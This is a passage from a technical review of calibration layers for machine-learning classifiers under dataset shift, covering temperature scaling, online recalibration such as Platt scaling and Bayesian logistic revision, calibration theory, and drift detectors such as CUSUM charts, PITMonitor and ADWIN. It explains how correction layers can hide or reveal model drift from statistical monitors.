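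Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer example in *Beyond Accuracy*. They put a simple classifier on top of 16 image networks, half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures, and fitted a temperature on 400 clean images for each of four classification tasks. They then added artificial clouds at five severity levels. At the middle level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The ECE of the satellite-trained networks, which had been 0.034 on clean images, was 0.400 without the temperature layer and 0.403 with it. For the general-purpose networks, it was 0.241 without the layer and 0.251 with it.

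### When the correction backfires

Early work on neural networks mostly found overconfidence, and shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. For such models, a temperature above 1 at least moves confidence in the right direction, by lowering it. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some newer models are underconfident instead. They compared three established image classifiers (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They fitted four kinds of layer on a tenth of the clean ImageNet validation images: temperature scaling, a version that mixes its output with the raw and uniform probabilities, isotonic regression, and smooth curves called splines. They then tested on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, of which 95 came from 19 kinds of corruption at five severities and two consisted of new photographs.

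On clean images the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. Before scaling, the ECE of the older models rose as corruption became more severe, while that of the newer ones fell because a growing shift toward overconfidence offset their initial underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs collected later by the original method, the ECE of the older models also rose, by between 0.016 and 0.051, and that of the newer ones fell by between 0.022 and 0.037.

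A layer fitted on clean images has already removed that caution, so none is left to offset the shift. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5 compared with no correction, and the other three layers also made calibration worse at those levels. EVA's corrected scores were worse than its raw ones even on ImageNet-V2. Correction still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because ResNet misclassifies them. ResNet and ViT benefited on both sets, and no layer had much effect on Swin.

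This result shows the first table's underconfident model in real networks. Someone monitoring only a newer model's raw ECE would have seen an improvement while accuracy fell. EVA's corrected scores were worse as probabilities but gave a better warning of the drop in accuracy.

This may not extend far beyond ImageNet. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the pictures, calibration error rose with classification error, as it does in older models. They attribute the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar images.

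### Layers fitted with unrelated images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, reached a more favourable view of fixed layers, partly because they changed how the layers were fitted. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on shifts that occur in practice, such as a different mammography scanner, another hospital's stain for tissue slides, or wildlife cameras in new places. They fitted some layers only on ordinary calibration images. For others, they added photographs of textures unrelated to the task and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well.

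For single models, the layers fitted with textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Once textures were included, the type of layer made no significant difference, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. Hekler and colleagues also found that complex layers lose their advantage as shift becomes severe. But they fitted every layer only on clean images, so their finding that correction can backfire does not contradict the results for layers fitted with textures.

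The two studies disagree about newer models on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, both before and after a shift. In the other study, newer models were worse calibrated on clean ImageNet data. The studies tested different things, however. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for eight separate tasks, while the other study mainly used finished ImageNet classifiers as they were.

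The textures help because their labels are evenly split, so the best prediction for them is also an even split. This raises the fitted temperature and makes the model less confident, but it often increases calibration error on familiar data. With ensembles of three models, adding textures often made calibration worse under shift as well, probably because averaging the models already lowers confidence.

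A deliberately cautious layer could hide drift from a monitor. It resembles the overcautious layer in the first table, whose errors were the same size before and after the drift. Its corrected scores may even become better calibrated as accuracy falls, so an alarm set to go off only when the ECE exceeds its launch value might miss the drift. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test any alarms, so this is an inference from how the layer works. Recording whether scores are too high or too low, as well as by how much, would remove most of the ambiguity.

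### An outdated certificate

The more common danger of a fixed layer is that people keep trusting the test it passed at launch. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, show that such a test can have little value. They trained a ResNet-50 on 383 subtypes to sort images into 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, then tested it on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories. The task had not changed and the images were not degraded.

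Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 1.4 percentage points on new pictures of familiar subtypes, which would pass most launch tests, but 17.8 points on unfamiliar subtypes. Without scaling, the figures were 2.5 and 21.7 points, so it helped a little on both, but the launch test measured only the familiar subtypes. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on unfamiliar ones, while the model's average raw confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Confidence would have fallen much more if familiar pictures had been blurred or otherwise corrupted until accuracy dropped by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9.

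Vector scaling is more flexible than temperature scaling because it adjusts each class separately, but it was less well calibrated on unfamiliar subtypes in a smaller dataset of 17 animal categories. Its ECE there was 25.3 points, compared with 19.6 for temperature scaling.

Launch tests are also a poor way to choose between models. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks by raw ECE on clean images and again under moderate cloud. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). A common safety measure is to send the least confident predictions to a person. As the clouds thickened, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions barely improved accuracy on the rest, because the networks made so many of their errors with high confidence.

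A developer can sometimes update the test without new labels by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrated language-model judges, notes that this works only if the same inputs still have the same outcomes and the old data cover the new cases. The old data are unlikely to cover entirely new subtypes.

An outdated certificate differs from masking in that comparing recent forecasts with recent outcomes would reveal the problem, whereas under masking the same comparison shows nothing wrong. The problem goes unnoticed because nobody has made the comparison or the outcomes are not available. In the experiment with 25 categories, the corrected confidence on unfamiliar subtypes was about 18 percentage points higher than the accuracy. A random sample of 100 labelled images from those subtypes would estimate accuracy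 with a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap would be hard to miss.

The sample has to come from the unfamiliar subtypes, though. If they make up only a tenth of the images, they add less than 2 points to the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, about as much as the error the model was allowed at launch. A monitor that averages over all images could miss that increase with or without a calibration layer.

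## Layers that keep updating

An updating layer corrects the raw score of each new case. Once the outcome is known, the layer adjusts its parameters and uses them to correct the next case. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* describes this process for hospital patients and makes no assumptions about how the data arise or how good the base model is.

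### Ways to adjust

The simplest method is to refit an ordinary layer at regular intervals, but the developer has to choose how far back the data should go. Suppose a base model gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 cases, and 90% of them have the event. After a sudden drift, it gives the same score to another 1,000 cases, but only 60% have the event. A layer fitted on all 2,000 cases turns 0.9 into 0.75, which is 15 points above the current rate. A layer fitted on the last 500 turns it into about 0.6, but its random error is about twice as large because it uses a quarter of the data.

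Online Platt scaling adjusts after every outcome instead. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, keep the usual slope *a* and intercept *b* and treat them as a small logistic regression that never stops learning. If the raw score is *p*, the corrected score *q* and the outcome *y*, the gradient of the log loss is

*g* = (*q* − *y*) × (logit(*p*), 1)

and the update is

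new (*a*, *b*) = old (*a*, *b*) − 10 × *A*⁻¹*g*

where *A* is a two-by-two matrix that starts at 100 times the identity matrix and grows by *gg*ᵀ with each case. Suppose the layer starts with no correction, the model gives a score of 0.9, and the event does not happen. The slope drops from 1 to 0.81 and the intercept from 0 to −0.09, so the next score of 0.9 becomes 0.845. If the event had happened, the next 0.9 would have become 0.905. The steps shrink as *A* grows, which keeps the layer steady on stable data but also slows its response to drift that comes late.

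Gupta and Ramdas tested the method on a simulated stream in which the true probability alternates between 10% and 90% across the input's range. The base model learned from the first 1,000 cases, and the inputs then drifted steadily into a range it had never seen. The error in the table is the average distance between the stated and the true probability, which is known because the data are simulated.

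| Cases | Base model: accuracy, error | With online Platt scaling: accuracy, error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 (training) | 88.0%, 0.10 | – |
| 1,501–2,000 | 81.2%, 0.18 | 81.7%, 0.19 |
| 3,501–4,000 | 43.1%, 0.55 | 62.2%, 0.36 |
| 5,501–6,000 | 23.6%, 0.64 | 87.8%, 0.13 |

By the end, the base model was usually wrong, and the layer had learned a negative slope that inverted the model's scores. Gupta and Ramdas report that the final corrected accuracy almost equaled the base model's accuracy on its training data. Someone who compared only those two figures would conclude that nothing had happened. A monitor that ran throughout would have caught the drop to 62% midway, when a slope and an intercept could not correct the base model's errors. At the end, a monitor could still detect the problem from the slope's negative sign.

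Bayesian logistic revision, or BLR, keeps a whole probability distribution over the layer's coefficients. It starts with a normal distribution around the initial correction, updates it with Bayes' theorem after each outcome, and averages its predictions over the result. BLR assumes that the right coefficients never change. Its variant MarBLR allows them to jump:

*θₜ* = *θₜ*₋₁ + *Wₜβₜ*

Here *θₜ* stands for the coefficients at time *t*, *Wₜ* is 1 with a small probability *α* and 0 otherwise, and *βₜ* is a normally distributed random step. Because MarBLR allows for occasional jumps in the coefficients, it gives less weight to old outcomes.

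### What the guarantees compare

BLR and MarBLR come with two guarantees, both stated as regret, which is the extra loss compared with some alternative. The loss here is the log loss, averaged over *T* cases:

Type I regret = max(0, average loss of the updating layer − average loss of the original model)

Type II regret = max(0, average loss of the updating layer − average loss of the best sequence of corrections in hindsight)

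Type I regret measures the harm from updating a model that would have been better left alone, while Type II regret measures the harm from updating too slowly. For BLR, the bound on Type I regret is of the order (*d* ÷ *T*) × log(1 + *T* ÷ *d*), where *d* is the number of coefficients, so it shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Its Type II bound adds a term that grows with how far the best correction moves over time. MarBLR follows such movement better, but its Type I bound adds *dα* log(1 + *δ*²*T* ÷ *d*), where *δ*² sets the size of the expected jumps, and this term does not shrink with more data. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* set the initial distribution so that Type I regret in the recalibration experiments could not exceed 5% of the original model's initial loss.

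Online Platt scaling has a similar guarantee. If the raw scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99, its total log loss exceeds that of the best single slope and intercept in hindsight by at most

2(*e*^*B* + 10*B*) log *T* + 1

where *B* limits the size of the slope and intercept in the comparison (√(*a*² + *b*²) ≤ *B*). With *B* = 1 and 10,000 cases, that is about 0.024 per case.

These guarantees protect users from a bad layer, but they reveal little about the base model, because every alternative in the comparison uses the same raw scores. If those scores became random, the best correction would be to give every case the average risk, and a layer that did so would have almost no Type II regret.

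### Calibration without knowledge

Forecasts can be well calibrated even when the forecaster knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, and an inspector scores the forecasts by the calibration term of the Brier score. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can bring the stated and observed probabilities arbitrarily close together on any sequence of outcomes, using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

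Forecasters must randomise because an opponent can defeat any predictable one. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or less and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast misses the observed frequency by at least 50 points. If the forecaster draws the forecast at random, the opponent may know the probability of each forecast but doesn't know which one will be drawn.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could calculate each day's probability of rain, round it to one of *N* evenly spaced values and announce the result. Rounding causes an error of at most 1/(2*N*), and chance adds at most ½√(*N* ÷ *T*) on average over *T* days. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about finite games, a single randomised strategy then guarantees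 the same error bound against all of them. With *T* = *N*³ the two errors add up to 1/*N*, so for *N* = 10, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 10 percentage points.

This proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it, but Foster published a simple rule in 1999 that also works. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and forecasts only their midpoints. If the past frequency of rain after one of these forecasts lies inside its bin, the rule repeats that forecast. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring bins where the lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high. Suppose it has rained on 42% of days with a forecast of 35%, 2 points above that bin's upper limit. Suppose it has also rained on 37% of days with a forecast of 45%, 3 points below that bin's lower limit. The rule then forecasts 35% with probability 3/5 and 45% with probability 2/5.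 At these odds, the expected changes in the two errors offset each other whether or not it rains.

Gupta and Ramdas ran this rule on five years of rain records from Pittsburgh. After about 2,000 forecasts, it predicted a 35% chance of rain every time. These forecasts were well calibrated, since the actual frequency was about 37%, but they did not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

A good calibration score from an updating layer is therefore no evidence that the base model is any good. One of Gupta and Ramdas's own methods makes this explicit. It sorts the outputs of online Platt scaling into bins of width *ε* and runs a separate copy of Foster's rule in each. Its expected calibration error is at most

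*ε* ÷ 2 + 2√(1 ÷ (*ε*²*T*))

for any sequence of outcomes. With bins of width 0.1 and a million cases, the limit is 0.07. The formula contains nothing about the base model, so the limit is the same for an excellent model and for a broken one.

The theorem does not say that every updating layer will be well calibrated. Online Platt scaling and BLR do not randomise, and they can fail on ordinary data if the calibration curve has a bend that a logistic correction cannot fit. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) proves that deterministic methods can still guarantee continuous calibration, a slightly weaker property in which the bins blend into each other instead of having sharp edges.

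### Stricter tests

Checking calibration separately on subsets of days, such as even days or days after rain, would expose some ignorant forecasters. For example, if the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated on all days, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

The forecaster can adapt to these tests too. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that for any countable set of such checks, some forecasting method passes all of them on every sequence of outcomes, again without knowing how the outcomes arise. The set can include every check that a computer program could carry out. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Lehrer's method for that largest set is not computable, so a few well-chosen checks may still expose a real layer.

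*Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) presents an even broader result by Alvaro Sandroni. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever they are, has a 1 − *ε* chance of passing. Then some randomised method has the same chance of passing without any knowledge of those probabilities. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

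A safety monitor can avoid this result by dropping the second condition. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the Brier score exceeds 0.2. A forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25, so stating the true probabilities no longer guarantees a pass. That would be unfair in a test of forecasters, but it is acceptable in a monitor, because the people who rely on the model need to know if outcomes have become so unpredictable that even true probabilities score badly.

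### Correcting without losing skill

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, draw a similar lesson and recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, which includes refinement, instead of by calibration alone. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun (2023), in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, add a second forecaster, who says 80% before wet days and 20% before dry ones. This forecaster is off by 20 points every day but has a Brier score of 0.04. A check of calibration alone would still rank the first forecaster higher, even though those forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

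Foster and Hart then ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing skill. In hindsight, it can do so by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on all the days that had that forecast. Their online method uses only the previous days with the same forecast. They call this "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the old ones by nearly all of the old calibration error.

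The method works because a running average is nearly as good as the final one. Let *a*₁, …, *aₙ* be the outcomes on the days with a particular forecast, and let *m* be the average of the outcomes before day *s*. Then

variance of the outcomes × *n* = Σ (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)(*aₛ* − *m*)²

The running average's total squared error is Σ (*aₛ* − *m*)², which exceeds the final average's total by Σ (*aₛ* − *m*)² ÷ *s*. This excess is at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*, which grows only as fast as log *n*. With ten different forecasts, each used 1,000 times, the Brier score of the corrected forecasts is less than 0.008 above the refinement of the original forecasts. The score can't be below the refinement, because the excess is never negative.

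The corrected Brier score of such a layer almost equals the base model's refinement over the same record, so the layer cannot hide a loss of skill from a monitor that tracks this score. A long record can still dilute a recent loss, and the averages become outdated after drift, as in the example with 2,000 cases.

Gupta and Ramdas applied this method to the output of online Platt scaling, grouping forecasts into tenths. They created drift in four public datasets by sorting the cases, for example by the age of a bank's clients. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the base model, a fixed layer or periodic refitting, and adding the running averages lowered it further. Sharpness, which rises as refinement improves, fell by only about 0.005.

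*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent to a standard problem in online learning. The method runs a separate learner for each distinct forecast and measures its loss against that of the best constant prediction. The total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of distinct forecasts times log *T*, and the paper proves that no method can do better in general for the Brier score. It also gives the first method for yes-or-no outcomes that reaches this rate while guaranteeing calibration.

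### Prediction sets that grow

Adaptive conformal prediction follows the same pattern with sets of possible answers in place of probabilities. A conformal method might answer "cat or fox" and aim to include the right answer 90% of the time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method after every outcome:

*αₜ*₊₁ = *αₜ* + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here *α* is the target miss rate, *αₜ* is the miss rate the method uses to build the current set, *γ* is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A lower *αₜ* produces larger sets. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers *αₜ* by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so the changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

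Adding up the updates shows that after *t* steps, the average miss rate differs from the target by exactly |*α*₁ − *αₜ*₊₁| ÷ (*γt*). The method includes every possible answer when *αₜ* is 0 or below and none when it is 1 or above, so *αₜ* never goes more than *γ* outside the range from 0 to 1. With the values above and *α*₁ = 0.1, the miss rate after 10,000 steps is guaranteed to be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever the model and the data.

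Suppose the model chooses among ten classes. If it is right 90% of the time, sets with one class are enough for 90% coverage. If drift reduces the model to random guessing, the sets grow to nine classes on average and still include the right answer 90% of the time. A monitor that tracks only coverage would therefore miss the drift, which shows up in the size of the sets.

### How well real layers keep up

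Real updating layers have limited data and respond late, so some miscalibration remains for a monitor to find. The BLR simulations used a locked model, 500 patients who arrived one at a time, and sudden changes in two subgroups. The calibration index, which is zero for a perfect calibration curve, averaged 0.910 for the locked model (0.828 in the paper's abstract), 0.346 with BLR and 0.301 with MarBLR, so the layers removed about two thirds of the error.

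The remaining error was uneven across subgroups. With MarBLR, the index was 0.176 in the subgroup that made up 80% of patients and 0.590 in the smaller one, because a single correction for all patients mostly fits the majority. When the layer could also use each patient's subgroup, the values were closer, at 0.233 and 0.498. A monitor that checks subgroups separately therefore has a better chance of finding drift hidden by an updating layer than one that checks only the whole population.

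The same methods did well on records of 108,002 admissions to UCSF Health between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted which patients would be diagnosed with COPD, a chronic lung disease. These diagnoses became less common over the period.

| COPD model | Average AUC | Average calibration index | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.904 | 1.526 | 0.099 |
| Locked, with BLR layer | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
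| Locked, with MarBLR layer | 0.907 | 0.450 | 0.079 |
| Combined with a regularly refitted model by MarBLR | 0.925 | 0.482 | 0.072 |

The layers greatly improved calibration but hardly changed the AUC. The AUC could shift slightly because a layer that changes over time can reorder patients from different weeks. The refitted model in the last row ranked patients better, but the calibration index was about the same as with the MarBLR layer alone, so someone who read only the index would have had no reason to retrain.

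Updating can also make calibration worse. Liu (2026) studied 40.4 million advertising impressions from ten days in 2014 in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* Three models predicted clicks, and Liu corrected each test day's predictions with Platt scaling or isotonic regression fitted on the six hours before that day. The correction raised the ECE in 14 to 17 of the 48 combinations of model, day and layer, depending on the training run. The ECE fell from 0.0098 to 0.0038 in the best case and rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112 in the worst.

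The likely reason is that the evening before differed from the following day. In the worst case, the model's predictions had been too low in the evening, so the layer raised the next day's predictions, which were already too high. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since each six-hour window held between 600,000 and 1 million impressions.

Lengthening the window helped only up to a certain length. The table covers the 36 combinations for which Liu could compare all window lengths on the same test data.

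| Fitting window | Combinations in which correction raised the ECE (of 36, range over three training runs) |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15–18 |
| 3 hours | 16–20 |
| 6 hours | 13–17 |
| 12 hours | 3–5 |
| 24 hours | 9–11 |

The range of hours mattered more than the number of impressions. A random 5% sample of the 12-hour window, with about as many impressions as a single hour, gave 88% of the full window's advantage over the one-hour window. Liu also tried using the model's ECE on the fitting window to predict when correction would do harm, but this did no better than always applying isotonic regression. These results come from one set of logs, so the best window may well be different elsewhere.

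The AUC never moved by more than 0.0002, but a monitor tracking the ECE of the corrected scores could have raised a false alarm about the base model. The worst case was a logistic regression on Wednesday, 29 October. Its raw scores were better calibrated than on any of the three previous test days, but Platt scaling more than doubled their calibration error. Comparing both the raw and corrected scores with the same outcomes would have shown that the calibration layer was at fault.

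## Control charts and drift detectors placed after the layer

One bad batch of forecasts may be bad luck, so a control chart adds up evidence across cases until a small but lasting change stands out from the noise. But if a calibration layer keeps correcting the forecasts before they reach the chart, the chart may have no evidence of the change to add up.

### How a CUSUM chart works

The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) dates from 1954. It adds up how far new values lie above their normal level and never lets the total fall below zero:

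*Uₜ* = max(0, *Uₜ*₋₁ + *Xₜ* − *μ*₀ − *K*)

Here *Xₜ* is the new value, *μ*₀ is the normal average and *K* is the reference value, an allowance that stops ordinary noise from adding up. The chart signals when *U* passes a limit *H*.

Suppose a ward normally has 10 alerts a day and its staff want to detect a rise to 14. The usual reference value is half of that rise, so *K* = 2. Daily counts of 11, 15, 13, 16 and 14 give totals of 0, 3, 4, 8 and 10. The chart signals on the fifth day, when the total exceeds its limit of 8. If the average rose only to 11, the total would tend to fall by 1 a day, because the shift is smaller than the reference value.

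The limit sets how often the chart gives false alarms. Statisticians measure this by the average run length, the average number of observations until a signal when nothing has changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a series whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. With a limit of 2, the chart signals 60 observations after the change. A limit of 1 would have led to a faster signal, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

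Much of the theory uses a version that adds up log-likelihood ratios. For each case, the ratio compares the outcome's probability under a specified change with its probability without one. The total tends to fall before the change and rise afterwards. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that, for a limit *b*, the run length grows in proportion to *e*^*b*, while the delay after a real change is about *b* ÷ *D*, where *D* is the total's average gain per case. Doubling the limit doubles the delay but roughly squares the run length.

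*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to finding the word at which a language model starts to make things up, explains the delay by the amount of evidence a detector needs. To allow one false alarm in *γ* observations, a detector must collect ln *γ* units, and each observation supplies *D* units on average. When *γ* is large, no detector can have an average delay shorter than ln *γ* ÷ *D* observations. A calibration layer on a drifting model reduces *D*, so it lengthens the delay for every detector that reads only the corrected output.

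### A chart for calibration

Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM chart for probability forecasts. It needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it also works for a model whose internals are secret. The user first specifies a loss of calibration worth detecting, as a slope *γₐ* and a factor *δₐ* that multiplies the odds. Applying these to a forecast *p* gives an alternative forecast *g*, and each case then contributes

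*W* = ln(*g* ÷ *p*) if the event happens, and ln((1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *p*)) if it does not

The statistic is *Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *Wₜ*). It rises when the alternative predicts the outcomes better than the stated forecasts do.

The chart's limit changes with the cases because some forecasts provide much more evidence than others. For example, a forecast of 0.5 provides no evidence of a change in slope, since any slope leaves it at 0.5. At each step, the software simulates several thousand sets of outcomes as if the forecasts were correct and uses them to extend earlier simulated runs of the chart that had not signalled. It then sets the limit so that a chosen small share of these runs exceeds it, which keeps the chance of a false alarm constant from step to step.

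In simulations with a false-alarm chance of 1 in 200 per step, the average run length for calibrated forecasts was between 205 and 234 steps. Franck and colleagues then introduced an error into the forecasts and tuned the chart to that error.

| True change in calibration | Average steps to a signal, one case per step | Three cases per step |
|---|---|---|
| Odds doubled | 36.8 | 19.5 |
| Odds halved | 38.4 | 18.7 |
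| Slope doubled | 43.1 | 18.0 |
| Slope halved | 28.2 | 16.3 |

These delays are optimistic, since nobody knows in advance which change will come.

Their second test again used the neural network that sorts vehicles from animals. This time they trained it without images of birds or planes, fitted a fixed calibration layer on 2,500 images that also had none, and monitored the corrected outputs with a chart tuned to a slope of 0.5. The chart did not signal during the first 3,500 images. From image 3,501 on, half of the images showed birds or planes, and the chart signalled at image 3,533. When the images used to train the network and fit the layer included every kind of object, the chart did not signal during any of the 7,500 monitored images.

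Both results came from the corrected outputs. The network was overconfident from the start, so on the raw outputs the statistic climbed from the first images, and a chart already far above its limit cannot show when the birds and planes arrive. A fixed layer therefore made this monitor usable. Monitoring the raw outputs of such a network would require comparing them with their calibration at launch instead of with perfect calibration.

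Detection also depended on the choice of alternative. Charts for a lower slope or higher odds detected the birds and planes, but charts for a higher slope or lower odds did not. Franck and colleagues suggest running several charts at once if the likely direction of change is unknown. They add that new objects would usually arrive more gradually than in their test, which would delay the signal.

### The same drift before and after correction

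The worked example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 shows what changes when an updating layer replaces a fixed one. The base model is calibrated until drift moves the event rates to 60% and 40%. Suppose the chart tests for exactly this change, a slope of 0.18, with a constant limit of 5. In the table, a surprise is an event after the lower score or a non-event after the higher one.

| | Before drift | After drift, raw output | After drift, fully corrected output |
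|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score, and the alternative tested | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.52 |
| Change in the statistic after a surprise | +1.39 | +1.39 | +0.19 |
| Change after any other outcome | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.15 |
| Share of surprises | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Average change per case | −0.23 | +0.31 | −0.013 |

On the raw output, the statistic gains about 0.31 per case and passes the limit after about 16 cases. On the fully corrected output, it loses about 0.013 per case, so only chance can raise an alarm. By a standard approximation, a chance alarm takes more than 10,000 cases on average, several times as long as before the drift. The layer has pulled the scores towards 0.5, where each outcome gives little information about the slope. Dynamic limits would return the false-alarm rate to its chosen value, but the alarms would still be unrelated to the drift.

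These illustrative calculations use an invented model and assume that the layer has already adjusted completely. The result for the raw output doesn't depend much on guessing the right slope. A chart that tests for a slope of 0.5 gains 0.26 per case and needs about 20 cases.

### Betting against a stable record

A chart with a finite run length will eventually give a false alarm, and so will an ordinary significance test repeated often enough. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) measured this for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Testing the accumulating data ten times raised the rate to 21%. Lowering the significance level to 0.5% per test reduced the rate to 3%, but this works only if the number of tests is fixed in advance.

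Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, designed PITMonitor so that the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the monitor runs. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the model gave to values up to and including the actual outcome. If a model forecasts a temperature of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 and the actual temperature is 22, the PIT is 0.84. PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1 when forecasts are calibrated, but too many lie near the ends when forecasts are overconfident.

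For yes-or-no outcomes, each PIT has to be drawn at random from a range. After a forecast of 0.9, the range is 0.1 to 1 if the event happens and 0 to 0.1 if it doesn't. In the worked example, 20% of the raw output's PITs lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 before the drift, and 47% do afterwards. The PITs of the fully corrected output are as evenly spread after the drift as before, so PITMonitor has no lasting change to detect in that output.

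PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among all PITs so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, whatever the shape of the distribution. The monitor bets against this by dividing the possible ranks into 100 bins and staking more on the bins where recent ranks have tended to fall. If it puts 2% of its money on a bin that should come up 1% of the time and the next rank lands there, its money doubles. Because nobody knows when drift will begin, it splits its initial stake among bets that start at different times.

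As long as the PITs are stable, these bets are fair, so a gambler can't average more than the initial stake, whatever rule they use for stopping. If the money had more than a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake, a gambler could average more than the stake by stopping at that moment. An alarm set at 20 times the stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often anyone checks it. This bound is known as Ville's inequality.

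PITMonitor's guarantee concerns the stability of calibration, not whether the forecasts are right. A model that has been badly overconfident since the first day can remain so indefinitely without triggering an alarm, while a sudden improvement in calibration may trigger one. On corrected outputs, an alarm could therefore reflect either the drift itself or the layer's later correction of its effects. Farran suggests checking the histogram of PITs after an alarm to see which way calibration moved.

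The signal also fades because each PIT after the change joins the record against which later PITs are ranked. If the change comes after 1,000 cases, then 1,000 cases later half of the record comes from the new conditions, and new ranks look more ordinary. A long stable history can also slow detection, since the bets have adapted to the old pattern and take longer to adapt to the new one. With an updating layer, the forecasts are meanwhile returning to normal, which leaves even less time to collect evidence.

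Farran compared PITMonitor with seven existing detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams. Each stream had 2,500 cases before the drift and 2,500 after it. The base model was a neural network without an updating layer. The table covers four of the eight detectors.

| Detector | False alarms before the drift | Drift detected: abrupt / gradual / local | Average delay in cases: abrupt / gradual / local |
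|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% / 90.0% / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% / 0.4% / 0.4% | 1 / 6 / 70 |

A stream with a false alarm could not count as a detection, but PITMonitor and ADWIN detected the drift in every other stream. The local drift began in a small part of the input space and spread in three stages, and PITMonitor usually did not accumulate enough evidence to raise an alarm until the later stages.

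Franck and colleagues point out that Page–Hinkley is another name for the CUSUM chart. Its result here mostly reflects its settings, because Farran ran all the older detectors with their default values, and a CUSUM chart can signal almost at once if its reference value and limit do not suit the data.

### Windows that change their length

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, the fastest reliable detector in that comparison. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as a model's errors, and repeatedly checks whether the older and newer parts have clearly different averages. If they do, it reports a change and drops the older part; otherwise, the window grows. Users therefore don't have to choose a fixed window length. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes that choice as difficult because a long window can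 miss rapid drift and a short one can miss gradual drift.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on ADWIN's false alarms, but Farran objects that these limits apply to a single window. Over an endless stream, false alarms accumulate as the number of comparisons grows. The benchmark's 0.9% false alarm rate is based on only 2,500 cases without drift.

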